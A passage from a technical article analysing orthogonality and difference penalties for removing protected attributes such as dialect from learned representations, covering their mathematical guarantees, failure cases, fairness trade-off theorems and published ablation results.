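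The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure, can detect non-linear overlap. It generalises the pairwise form of the difference loss for centred features by replacing the dot products with other measures of similarity, such as $e^{-\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which falls as the shared vectors $c_i$ and $c_j$ move apart. With a suitable similarity measure for each of the two quantities being compared, the population value of HSIC is zero only when they are independent, but a batch gives only an estimate of that value.

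Two methods apply HSIC to the shared representation and the attribute labels. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds this term to a squared-cosine penalty, while *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of a difference loss. The term does not depend on what the private encoder has captured, so it is less clear why a private representation is needed. Shkabrii and colleagues answer that the private representation gives the attribute "a destination". That is a plausible intuition about training, but a network can also discard information without storing it elsewhere.

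*The model has to perform the task without the information the penalty removes.* Words that matter for sentiment, such as "ain't nobody", may also reveal dialect. If the encoder can't represent sentiment without dialect, either accuracy falls or the representation still reveals dialect. In medicine, the protected attribute may be useful for the diagnosis. *FairREAD* (2024) separates demographic attributes from the representation of a chest X-ray and then fuses them back in, which seems inconsistent with the assumption that the task never needs them.

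If the shared and private vectors must occupy perpendicular directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, each direction reserved for a protected attribute leaves one fewer for the task. To protect several attributes without using up too many directions, Deng and colleagues encode race, sex and age together and reserve only the $k$ strongest directions of that joint representation, with $k$ much smaller than $d$.

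### Joint training or a frozen attribute encoder

Wu and colleagues train both branches together. This takes a single training run, but it has a drawback because the penalty is symmetric. If a grammatical cue remained in the shared representation and the private encoder started to record it, the overlap would grow and so would the penalty. The difference loss thus discourages the private encoder from capturing the leftover cues that the loss is supposed to help remove, and only the dialect error encourages the encoder to capture them.

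When both branches share their lower layers, joint training can also make dialect easily available to the shared representation, because the dialect error trains those layers to represent dialect. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by not using the attribute error to update the common layers.

Tang and colleagues freeze a pretrained image model and attach two sets of small trainable modules, called adapters, one for the task and one for the attribute. They limit the length of the private representation and add random noise to it before passing it to the task classifier. They also prevent the task error from changing the attribute adapters through this path.

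Shkabrii and colleagues use one encoder and a learned mask that assigns each number in the encoder's output to one of the two representations. A number goes to the shared representation if it varies less within task classes than within groups. The size of each representation therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

The alternative is to train the attribute encoder first and then freeze it, as Deng and colleagues do with a completely separate encoder. In the batch of four tweets, the private numbers would stay at 1 and −1, and the shared encoder would have to make the whole correction. Freezing prevents the attribute encoder from lowering the penalty by losing information about dialect, but it also prevents the encoder from learning any cues it missed in the first stage.

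Freezing also changes which examples need attribute labels. Joint training needs examples with these labels while the shared encoder is learning. In the second stage of the frozen design, the loss uses only the task labels and the frozen encoder's outputs, so the attribute labels could come from a different dataset, provided the encoder also works on the new examples. Neither approach needs attribute labels to make predictions.

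### Representations, adversaries or adapter weights

The penalties differ even among methods that act on the two representations. Deng and colleagues limit how much of each task vector lies in the reserved directions and add a penalty much like the original difference loss. They call this second penalty a covariance loss, but the printed formula subtracts each image's average over features, rather than each feature's average over images as a covariance requires. Sarhan and colleagues pull the two representations towards fixed distributions centred on perpendicular points, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), without computing an overlap.

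Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, have no private encoder and apply the difference loss to the adversaries. Several adversaries that start from different random weights tend to learn much the same thing, so adding more of them helps little. If $H_i$ contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary $i$ for a batch, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert H_i^\top H_j\rVert_F^2 .$$

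Ideally, one adversary would then detect dialect from spelling and another from grammar, and the encoder would have to hide both cues. The penalty makes the adversaries differ from each other but does not compare the shared representation with anything, so all the removal comes from gradient reversal. This approach needs attribute labels throughout adversarial training. The penalty's weight must also be chosen carefully, because the adversaries can lower the penalty by shrinking their hidden outputs. Han and colleagues found that when the weight was too large, the adversaries could not learn the attribute well. *EMO-Debias* (2025) uses the same idea, with three adversaries, to hide gender in speech emotion recognition.

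A third option is to penalise overlap between weights. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has task labels and a compliance officer who has attribute labels for a separate dataset. They may share adapters, but not data or classifiers. Each adapter is a small correction to a frozen pretrained model, made by multiplying two thin matrices. The officer trains an attribute adapter and freezes it. The developer then trains a task adapter with a penalty on its overlap with the attribute adapter. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) instead uses an adversary to train a separate debiasing adapter for each attribute.

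Kamalaruban and colleagues give the penalty as $\lVert A_t^\top A_s - I\rVert_F^2$, where $A_t$ and $A_s$ are the matrices of the task adapter and the attribute adapter. This is smallest when $A_t^\top A_s$ equals the identity matrix $I$, whereas orthogonality requires it to equal zero. Together with their other penalty, which pushes each matrix towards perpendicular columns of length 1, it would reward making the two adapters the same. The $I$ is probably a slip, since they describe the term as discouraging correlation between the adapters.

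Even the corrected penalty would not guarantee uncorrelated representations, because it does not depend on the data. If a layer's input $x$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the cross-covariance between $A_t^\top x$ and $A_s^\top x$ is $A_t^\top \Sigma A_s$. When $A_t^\top A_s = 0$, this cross-covariance is guaranteed to be zero only if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is unlikely inside a trained network. The penalty also does not change the pretrained weights, so any information about the attribute that the original model passes to the classifier can still reach it.

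## What a zero penalty does and does not guarantee

The difference loss compares the shared representation with the private one, whereas a claim that dialect has been removed from the shared representation is about how that representation relates to the dialect label. Any proof linking the loss to this claim has to go through the private representation, and it succeeds in one case.

### From zero cross-covariance to linear guardedness

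Let $c$ be the shared vector of a random tweet, $p$ its private vector, and $s$ its dialect, with 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE. Suppose that dialect is an exact linear function of the private vector plus a constant, $s = w^\top p + b$. If every shared feature has zero covariance with every private feature, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c, s) = \operatorname{Cov}(c, p)\,w = 0 .$$

The constant $b$ drops out because a constant does not vary with anything.

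For an attribute with two values, zero covariance is a statement about averages. If $q$ is the share of AAE tweets, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c_k, s) = q\,\big(E[c_k \mid s=1] - E[c_k]\big)$$

for each shared feature $c_k$. This is zero only when the AAE average equals the overall average, and then the SAE average must equal it too.

*LEACE* proves that when two dialect groups have the same average vector, no linear predictor of dialect can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor. Suppose a predictor gives each tweet the score $v^\top c + b_0$. Because the score is linear, both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each group is at least the loss from giving every tweet in the group that average score. A predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well as the original.

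Logistic regression illustrates the converse. Start from the best constant prediction, which gives every tweet the probability $q$ of being AAE. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights $v$ is then

$$E[(q - s)\,c] = -\operatorname{Cov}(c, s).$$

A linear attacker can lower its loss with a small step in the weights if the covariance is not zero. If the covariance is zero, no small step lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex in the weights, no larger step does either. *LEACE* uses the same kind of first-order condition to prove the converse for any number of groups.

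The theorem is narrower for attributes that take many values, such as age. For these, *LEACE* extends the result only to linear predictors scored by squared error. *LEACE* also lists "statistical parity" of every linear classifier among the equivalent conditions. Parity here can only refer to average scores, because applying a cut-off to the scores treated the groups differently in the four clusters described earlier.

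### When the private representation fits the attribute only partly

The proof needs dialect to be an exact linear function of the private vector, and the dialect classifier on the private side does not require that. It only has to separate the groups. In the following example, with four equally common kinds of tweet, the sign of the private number always gives the right dialect:

| Kind of tweet | Private number | Shared number |
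|---|---|---|
| AAE, strong spelling cue | 3 | −1 |
| AAE, weak spelling cue | 1 | 3 |
| SAE, weak spelling cue | −1 | −3 |
| SAE, strong spelling cue | −3 | 1 |

The products of the two columns are −3, 3, 3 and −3, which add up to zero. Both columns have mean zero, so the cross-covariance is also zero. But the shared number averages 1 for AAE and −1 for SAE. Logistic regression can use this difference, and a cut-off at 2 classifies three of the four kinds correctly.

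The overlap is in the part of dialect that the linear fit misses. Write $s = w^\top p + b + e$, where $e$ is the error of the best linear fit. With zero cross-covariance,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c, s) = \operatorname{Cov}(c, e),$$

and nothing in the penalty makes the right-hand side small. If AAE counts as 1 and SAE as −1, the best fit in the example is 0.4 times the private number. It misses by −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, and the shared number is exactly five times this error.

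How much can leak this way depends on $R^2$, the share of the variance in dialect that the linear fit explains. The standard deviation of $e$ is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times that of $s$, and a covariance can never exceed the product of two standard deviations, so

$$|\operatorname{corr}(c_k, s)| \le \sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

The example has $R^2 = 0.8$, and its correlation of 0.45 is the highest that value allows. An $R^2$ of 0.95 still allows a correlation of 0.22, which means the averages of two equal-sized groups can differ by 0.45 standard deviations of the feature.

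At the other extreme, if the private encoder has learned nothing about dialect, $R^2 = 0$ and the limit is 1. Suppose the private number records only whether a tweet is long, the shared number is dialect itself, and length is unrelated to dialect. The penalty is then zero, even though the shared representation fully reveals dialect. Designs that never train the private encoder to predict the attribute run this risk.

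Privacy does not require a zero penalty either. If the private vector contains both dialect and topic, the shared vector contains only topic, and topic is unrelated to dialect, the penalty is positive even though the shared vector reveals nothing about dialect. Lowering the penalty could then remove topic information that is useful to the task classifier.

### Linear overlap that the formulas miss

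The derivation assumes that the penalty is computed from covariances, but several versions of it aren't. The printed formula of Bousmalis and colleagues, for example, multiplies the encoders' outputs without first subtracting their means. Suppose the private feature $s$ is 0 for tweets in one dialect and 1 for tweets in the other, and the shared feature is $1 - s$. One of the two is always zero, so the penalty is zero even though the shared feature identifies the dialect of every tweet.

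After centring, the overlap produces a nonzero penalty. If the groups are of equal size, the centred private and shared values are ½ and −½ for AAE, and −½ and ½ for SAE. Each product is −¼, so the products sum to −1 in a batch of four tweets, and the penalty is 1.

Something similar holds for any two features from rectified linear units, whose outputs are never negative. If their average product is zero, their covariance is

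$$\operatorname{Cov}(c_k, p_l) = 0 - E[c_k]\,E[p_l] .$$

This is negative unless one of the features is always zero, so two active features with a zero uncentred penalty must be correlated.

A cosine penalty compares the two vectors of one tweet, so it misses the duplication in the vectors described earlier, $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$, with $s$ now 1 or −1. Swapping the private encoder's two outputs would raise the cosine from 0 to 1 without changing the information they contain. The centred difference loss detects the duplication in either order.

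Shrinking a representation also lowers the penalty without removing information. If the private encoder multiplies its output by 0.01, the penalty becomes 10,000 times smaller. But dialect is still a linear function of the private vector, with weights 100 times as large, and dialect's covariance with the shared vector is unchanged. An exact zero would stay zero after rescaling, but training never reaches one, and a small penalty means little unless we know the scale of both representations.

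The code that Bousmalis and colleagues released divides each centred vector by its length to prevent shrinking, but this can make the penalty zero even when the shared numbers still differ by dialect. For example, if the shared numbers are those in the table, −1, 3, −3 and 1, and the private number is 1 for AAE and −1 for SAE, then dialect is an exact linear function of the private number. A true covariance of zero would therefore guarantee that the shared numbers have the same average for both dialects. Here the products add up to 4 and the centred formula gives 16, which correctly reflects the overlap. But the code first turns the shared numbers into −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the products cancel and the penalty is zero. The task classifier still receives the original numbers, whose averages for the two dialects differ by 2.

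With vectors of more dimensions, the code also keeps each vector's direction and discards its length, so it can miss dialect information in the lengths. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the batch would avoid both this problem and the shrinking, because the matrix entries would then be true correlations.

### The Gaussian case and its use in DiSan

In one well-known case, zero cross-covariance rules out dependence of every kind. It requires all the shared and private features together to follow a single joint Gaussian distribution. Liu and colleagues rely on this case to justify the penalty in DiSan, the text sanitiser mentioned in the previous section. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{pp}$ be the covariance matrices of the two representations and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of both together. The mutual information between them is

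$$I(c; p) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_{cc}|\,|\Sigma_{pp}|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where the bars denote determinants. If the cross-covariance is zero, $|\Sigma|$ equals $|\Sigma_{cc}|\,|\Sigma_{pp}|$, the logarithm is zero, and the two representations are independent. The shared representation is then also independent of anything that the private one determines. If that includes dialect, no attacker can do better than the baseline.

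Zero covariance does not guarantee that two representations are independent, even if each is Gaussian on its own. Let $p$ be a standard Gaussian variable, and let a fair coin toss decide whether $c$ equals $p$ or $-p$. Both variables are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but they always have the same absolute value, so an attribute that depends only on the absolute value of $p$ can be recovered exactly from $c$.

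The Gaussian assumption also fits badly with the private encoder's purpose. An encoder that separates the groups well tends to produce one cluster of vectors per group, and a distribution with several clear clusters is not Gaussian. DiSan's private vectors are meant to distinguish seven organisations, so they are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution.

The larger difficulty is that DiSan does not minimise the quantity in the lemma. Its encoder produces 256 shared and 256 private numbers for every token of a text. Liu and colleagues average these over the text to get one shared vector $\bar c$ and one private vector $\bar p$, and the penalty is

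$$\cos^2(\bar c, \bar p) = \left(\frac{\bar c^\top \bar p}{\lVert \bar c\rVert\,\lVert \bar p\rVert}\right)^2,$$

apart from a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The lemma is about how features vary together from one text to the next, while the cosine compares coordinates within a single text.

A zero cosine between the shared and private vectors does not imply a zero cross-covariance, or vice versa. The duplicated vectors have a cosine of zero but a non-zero cross-covariance. For the other direction, let the shared vector be $(2, u)$ and the private vector $(2, s)$, where $u$ and $s$ are independent and each equal to $1$ or $-1$ with probability $1/2$. The vectors are independent, so their cross-covariance is zero, but their cosine is 1 when $u = s$ and 0.6 otherwise, so the squared-cosine penalty averages 0.68.

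The lemma's assumptions rule out the case it is supposed to justify, in which the penalty is zero for every text. The lemma assumes that $\Sigma$ is positive definite, so the Gaussian spreads over every direction. Under such a distribution, two vectors are exactly perpendicular with probability zero.

Liu and colleagues also plot the cosines for each organisation and take their clustering around zero as a sign of successful separation. But small cosines are expected even without training, because two unrelated random directions in 256 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/256, about 0.004. Liu and colleagues do call orthogonality a "geometric proxy", and they also tested the term by removing it. However, the mathematics does not support the stronger claim in their summary that orthogonality implies zero mutual information under Gaussian assumptions.

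Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) give a valid version of the argument in *CausalAdv*, a method for making image classifiers resist small malicious changes to their input. They compute "content" and "style" as two linear functions, $W_c r$ and $W_s r$, of one representation $r$, which they assume to be Gaussian with covariance matrix $M$. Content and style are then independent when $W_c M W_s^\top = 0$, so they weight their orthogonality condition by $M$. As with the adapter weights in the previous section, this matters when features are correlated. If $r$ has two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their outputs have covariance 0.5. Replacing the second direction with (−0.5, 1) makes the covariance zero.

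One could instead minimise the mutual information itself, with no Gaussian assumption. Gholami, Sahu and colleagues (2018) considered this in *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation*, but called the mutual information between shared and private features intractable because the features' joint distribution is too complex. The paper, which Bousmalis co-authored, also says that the orthogonality constraint of domain separation networks "may not be strong enough to remove redundancy". This refers mainly to redundancy between the private representations of different domains, which the original loss never compares.

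Gholami and colleagues therefore use a domain classifier to increase the information about the domain in the private features and reduce it in the shared ones. This does not make the two representations independent, since both could still contain the digit. That would be acceptable for protecting an attribute, because only the information about the attribute in the shared representation matters. But the classifier only estimates that information, and one trained against the encoder can fail for the reasons given earlier for adversaries.

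### Information that a linear test cannot find

Without the Gaussian assumption, even a correctly centred penalty and a perfect private encoder leave room for dialect in the shared representation. Let $s$ and $u$ be independent fair signs, where $s$ is the dialect and $u$ is some unrelated property of the tweet. The private representation is $s$ and the shared representation is $(u, us)$. Both cross-covariances are zero:

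$$E[u \cdot s] = E[u]\,E[s] = 0, \qquad E[us \cdot s] = E[u] = 0 .$$

These are the four clusters from the opening section, where the product of the two shared numbers gives the dialect of every tweet.

The best logistic regression can do here is give every tweet a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Yet the rule "AAE if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is also linear, apart from the cut-off, and gets three of the four clusters right. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the error rate is not convex. Used as a logistic score, the sum minus 1 gives the three correct clusters a margin of 1 and the wrong one a margin of −3. The average loss is about 1.00, worse than the constant prediction, because the loss on the wrong cluster is so large.

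Even when two groups have equal averages, a cut-off can separate them with accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose the groups are equally large and a single shared number is 0 for every SAE tweet, 1 for 99% of AAE tweets and −99 for the remaining 1%. Both groups average zero. A cut-off at 0.5 identifies the dialect correctly in 99.5% of cases, while the best logistic regression outputs a probability of one half for every tweet. Real encoders may not produce such extreme outliers, but the theorem does not exclude them.

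A common test fits a linear attacker to the representations. He and colleagues point out that if the groups' averages are equal on the data used to fit the attacker, the fully trained attacker gives every example the same score. It then performs at chance level by construction, so the result is not evidence about nonlinear attackers or new data.

Even when every feature has zero covariance with a protected attribute, a task classifier's predictions can still depend on that attribute. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, adjust a dataset so that every feature has zero covariance with a group variable. They apply the method to brain scans, grouped by scanner, and records of defendants, grouped by race. The abstract states that predictions from any algorithm will be statistically independent of the group,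 but the body of the paper limits this claim to models that are linear in the features and notes that nonlinear dependence may remain. Even for linear models, the adjustment directly guarantees only zero covariance between the prediction and the group, which is weaker than independence.

In their study of defendants, Aliverti and colleagues deal with part of the problem by adding products of features before the adjustment. For the shared representation $(u, us)$, this would add the product $s$, and the covariance would reveal the leak. But a representation with 300 numbers has 44,850 pairwise products, and even checking all of them can miss a leak. If $v$ is another independent sign, dialect can be recovered from the representation $(u, v, uvs)$ only by multiplying all three numbers.

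Even a sigmoid, the function that turns a classifier's score into a probability, is nonlinear enough that it can reintroduce a correlation with the attribute. Suppose three AAE tweets have scores of 2, −1 and −1, and three SAE tweets have scores of −2, 1 and 1. Both groups have an average score of zero, but the average probability is 47% for the AAE tweets and 53% for the SAE tweets.

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, measured this effect on chest X-rays. They took representations from a pretrained image model, removed every linear trace of sex, age and race, and trained a classifier with a sigmoid output to detect fluid around the lungs. They then regressed its predictions on the protected attributes. The linear correction reduced the coefficient for age from 2.237 to 0.453 and moved the one for Black patients from −0.483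 to −0.117. Both remained statistically significant, so the theorem's guarantee did not extend to the predictions. A correction they designed for the sigmoid brought the coefficients to −0.011 and −0.001.

The difference loss does nothing to prevent an encoder from representing an attribute nonlinearly, though whether training would lead it to do so is a separate question. The loss's gradient with respect to the shared representation $H_c$ is $2H_pH_p^\top H_c$, which contains the cross-covariance $H_p^\top H_c$ as a factor, so the gradient is zero once the cross-covariance is zero. An adversary with a hidden layer might still detect an attribute encoded as the product of two features and continue to train the encoder to remove it.

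*LEACE* leaves open whether gradient-based training would get around a linear constraint by encoding attributes "in completely nonlinear ways". It also conjectures that no practical edit can protect a representation against every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. As some evidence for this, earlier nonlinear methods fitted with one kernel (a measure of similarity between vectors) did not protect well against attackers using another.

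### Attributes correlated with the task

If dialect and sentiment are correlated, no penalty can remove all information about dialect without making sentiment predictions less accurate. Suppose, as in the opening section, that half of the tweets are AAE, and that 80% of AAE tweets but only 20% of SAE tweets are positive. Someone who knows only a tweet's sentiment label can then guess its dialect with 80% accuracy. The predictions of a classifier that is always right about sentiment match those labels, so they reveal dialect equally well.

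He and colleagues express the limit as a ranking score, the probability that a random AAE tweet gets a higher score than a random SAE tweet, with ties counted as half. From the sentiment label alone, the best possible value is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is the difference between the groups' shares of positive tweets. Here $\beta$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. They prove that no attacker can exceed it if the representation adds nothing about dialect among tweets with the same sentiment. An attacker above the ceiling has therefore found additional leakage, but one below it may simply have missed some.

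A zero penalty with a perfect private encoder asks for more than this ceiling, because it does not allow even the linear trace of dialect that sentiment itself carries. A shared feature equal to the sentiment label $y$, coded 0 or 1, has a covariance of 0.15 with dialect. The encoder can cancel this by using dialect itself and outputting $y - 0.6s$:

| Tweets | Share of data | Shared number |
|---|---|---|
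| Positive, AAE | 40% | 0.4 |
| Positive, SAE | 10% | 1 |
| Negative, AAE | 10% | −0.6 |
| Negative, SAE | 40% | 0 |

Both dialect groups now average 0.2, so the covariance is zero and the penalty is satisfied. A cut-off at 0.2 still classifies sentiment perfectly. But each kind of tweet has its own value, so a classifier can identify every author's dialect from the shared number, compared with only 80% from the plain sentiment label.

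He and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable for linear measures. The covariance splits into a part within sentiment labels and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c, s) = E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(c, s \mid y)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(y)\,(m_1 - m_0)(\rho_1 - \rho_0).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average shared vectors of positive and negative tweets, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the fractions of those tweets written in AAE. If the averages carry a sentiment signal and dialect is correlated with sentiment, the second term is not zero. The total can then be zero only if the first term cancels the second, which requires a difference between dialects among tweets with the same label. In the table, this difference is −0.6 for both labels. A designer therefore has to choose between removing the overall leak and removing the leak within each label, or else give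 up the linear sentiment signal.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove what it costs to remove the dependence from the predictions altogether. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups obey

$$\text{Err}_{\text{AAE}} + \text{Err}_{\text{SAE}} \ge \big|P(y=1 \mid \text{AAE}) - P(y=1 \mid \text{SAE})\big| .$$

In each group, the share of tweets the classifier labels positive can differ from the true share by at most that group's error rate, because only misclassified tweets make the two shares differ. Under parity, the predicted share is the same number $r$ in both groups. The distances from $r$ to the two true shares add up to at least the distance between those shares, so the two groups' error rates must also add up to at least that distance.

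If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are truly positive, a classifier that labels the same share of each group positive has error rates that add up to at least 60 points across the two groups, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more. The classifier can reach this limit by labelling half of each group positive and making only the mistakes this requires, which gives an error rate of 30% in both.

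The theorem assumes demographic parity, which a zero penalty does not ensure. The classifier in the table has zero covariance and makes no errors, which is possible because it violates parity by labeling 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets positive. Readers can use this to check reported results. If the groups' true shares of positives differ and a method loses little accuracy in either group, its predictions still depend on the group, even if its penalty is zero.

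Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations that differ somewhat between groups, and it connects the error rates to attackers. Suppose that an attacker with unlimited capacity, tested on equally many tweets from each group, has accuracy $A$. The total variation distance between the groups' representations, which appears in their bound, is then $2A - 1$, so

$$\text{Err}_{\text{AAE}} + \text{Err}_{\text{SAE}} \ge \big|P(y=1 \mid \text{AAE}) - P(y=1 \mid \text{SAE})\big| - (2A - 1).$$

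With the same 60-point difference, if no attacker can exceed 60% accuracy, the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 40 points. Zero error requires $A$ to be at least 80%, the limit from the start of this example.

One test of the trade-off used census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Gender was the protected attribute, and an adversary was used to hide it. Without the adversary, the two groups' error rates summed to 0.275, and the gap between their rates of positive predictions was 0.189. With the adversary's weight at 5, the gap fell to 0.032 and the sum of the error rates rose to 0.295. At a weight of 50, the gap was 0.028 and the sum was 0.360.

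These results are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it. At exact parity, the theorem requires the errors to add up to at least 0.197, and the classifier's errors already exceeded that total before any debiasing. The theorem did not require the later rise in error, which may be due more to the difficulty of training with a high adversary weight. Most of the improvement in parity came with very little loss of accuracy.

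Zhao and Gordon also prove an upper bound on the difference between the groups' error rates. The difference is at most the sum of the unavoidable noise in each group's labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. Making the representation independent of the attribute removes only the distance between the representations. In the earlier example of a word that signals good mood more reliably in SAE than in AAE, the representation is independent of dialect and the best rule is the same for both groups. But the noise is 10% in SAE and 40% in AAE, so the error rates still differ by 30 points. On the census data, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 with the strongest one.

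## Experiments that take the penalty away

The proofs cover the case where the penalty is exactly zero, which training never achieves. A penalty may still help in practice without a guarantee, and researchers usually test this with an ablation. They train the same network with the penalty and again with the penalty's weight set to zero, then attribute the difference in results to the penalty.

Suppose guessing a tweet's dialect gives 50% accuracy, and a new attacker reaches 70% on a shared representation trained without the penalty and 60% on one trained with it. The penalty then reduces leakage by 10 points and leaves another 10. Even a fall to 50% would show only that this attacker could not detect dialect in the representation.

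The penalty's measured contribution also depends on the rest of the network. If an adversary alone reduces the attacker's accuracy to 60%, and the penalty acts on the same cues, then removing the penalty from a network that uses both has no effect, even though the penalty might have helped on its own. Results also vary somewhat by chance between training runs of the same network. Reusing settings tuned for the full network puts the reduced one at a disadvantage.

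### Accuracy in a new domain

Bousmalis and colleagues took their best network, the one with an adversary, and set the weight of the difference loss to zero. Accuracy on the target images fell in all four of the experiments they checked. The table also includes their results for a network that had an adversary but no private encoders, decoder or difference loss:

| Source and target domains | Adversary only | Domain separation without the difference loss | Full domain separation network |
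|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 77.4% | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic digits to photographed house numbers | 90.3% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| Photographed house numbers to MNIST | 70.7% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic traffic signs to real ones | 92.9% | 91.9% | 93.0% |

Accuracy drops by 1.1 to 3.0 points when the penalty is removed. The choice of test images can't explain the drops, because the test sets are large. With 26,032 house-number images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points. Variation between training runs might explain part of the drops, but the published results don't include the spread across runs.

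The difference loss accounts for most of the improvement over the adversary in some experiments but not in others. Between house numbers and MNIST, the full network scores 12 points higher than the adversary alone, and it still scores almost 10 points higher without the difference loss. For the synthetic digits and the traffic signs, adding only the private encoders and the decoder lowers the score by about a point, and adding the difference loss as well raises it to slightly above that of the adversary alone.

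In another test, Bousmalis and colleagues kept the difference loss and replaced their reconstruction loss with ordinary mean squared error, which also penalises errors in overall brightness. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, 89.0%, 79.5% and 92.1%, about as much as it did without the difference loss. Both changes may matter that much, but similar drops would also appear if the other settings suited the full network best.

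None of these figures measures leakage. Bousmalis and colleagues did not train an attacker to recover the domain from the shared representation, and accuracy on MNIST-M can rise even if the domain remains perfectly recoverable.

A recent ablation in robotics looks similar to these ten-year-old results. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) adds shared and private representations to SpatialVLA, a model that controls a robot. In simulated tasks, the full method raised the average success rate from 43.1% to 50.3%. The rate was 49.0% without the penalty that keeps the two representations apart, and 47.9% without the reconstruction loss. Again the penalty helps a little with the task, but the success rates don't show what the shared representation reveals.

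### Reviews and other text

The text classifier of Liu, Qiu and Huang, described earlier, is sometimes given as a reason to add a difference loss to a language model. They trained it on 16 sets of reviews, most with about 1,400 training examples and all with 400 test examples. Separate networks for each set had an average error rate of 18.0%. Sharing a single encoder across all sets lowered this to 15.3%, and adding private encoders lowered it to 14.9%. Adding both an adversary and a difference loss lowered it further, to 13.9%.

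The last step improved results on 14 of the 16 sets, but it added two components at once, so these results don't show how much the difference loss contributed. Liu, Qiu and Huang credit the one-point gain to the adversary. In a second experiment, they trained on 15 sets, froze the shared encoder and used it alone to classify the remaining set. The average error was 15.6% without the two components and 14.7% with them. This suggests that the shared encoder learned something more general with them, though this experiment didn't test the two components separately either.

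Their only evidence specific to the penalty comes from examining individual neurons. In the network without the two components, "infantile" and "cheap" activated neurons in both the shared encoder and the private encoder for films. In the full network, the typical words listed for the shared encoder were general ones such as "good" and "poor", and "infantile" appeared only on the private side. They also show a review of a pushchair in which a baby falls "asleep". The network without the two components treats the word as negative, as it would be in a film review, and the full network does not. They introduce the comparison as a way to understand the orthogonality constraint, but conclude from it that adversarial learning is important. A few selected words and one sentence are in any case too little evidence to establish what the penalty does.

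Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the two components separately. They used six of the review sets and a second group of six less related tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They ran each experiment three times, and the scores below are averages over the six tasks in each group. The "three other methods" are training on grammatical analysis as well, letting tasks exchange features through learned gates, and giving all tasks a common label space.

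| Network | Six review sets | Six less related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 83.92 | 72.55 |
| Difference loss | 86.74 | 73.51 |
| Adversary | 87.06 | 74.81 |
| Adversary and difference loss | 86.99 | 73.19 |
| Three other methods | 87.48 | 76.90 |
| Three other methods and difference loss | 87.47 | 75.59 |

The network with the difference loss alone scored 2.82 points higher than the separate networks on the reviews and 0.96 points higher on the other tasks. The separate networks have no shared encoder, so these gains combine the benefit of sharing with that of the penalty. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report a network with shared and private encoders but neither the penalty nor the adversary. It scored 86.90 on the reviews and 74.55 on the other tasks, slightly better than the network with the difference loss. Its shared encoder had three layers instead of one,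 so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that sharing produced most or all of the gain.

The cleaner tests add the penalty to a network that already has a shared encoder. For the reviews, this made almost no difference. For the less related tasks, it lowered the average score by 1.6 points when added to the adversary and by 1.3 points when added to the three other methods. Much of this loss comes from one task, rating how similar two sentences are, where the score fell from 71.9 to 65.3 with the adversary and from 73.4 to 68.0 with the three other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that when tasks have little in common, the penalty may stop the shared encoder from getting enough useful information. They fixed the penalty's weight at 0.01, so a smaller weight might have done less harm.

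### Smiles, noses and a penalty that also uses the labels

For a protected attribute, a change in task accuracy matters less than a change in how differently the classifier treats the groups. Tang and colleagues measured this difference as they built up their face classifier one component at a time. They first added two sets of adapters and a loss that penalises unequal predictions, then their orthogonality loss.

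In smile recognition with gender as the attribute, the orthogonality loss reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 5.8 to 4.4 points, but in big-nose recognition with age as the attribute, the gap grew from 12.2 to 13.5 points. Accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively. The changes in the gap are small, since the gap in Tang and colleagues' finished system had a standard deviation of about one point over three runs. The orthogonality loss also contains the HSIC term on the attribute labels, so even the improvement for smiles may not come from separating the two representations. Tang and colleagues ran attackers only on the finished system, so their ablation doesn't show whether the loss reduced leakage.

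### Orthogonal means and an entropy term

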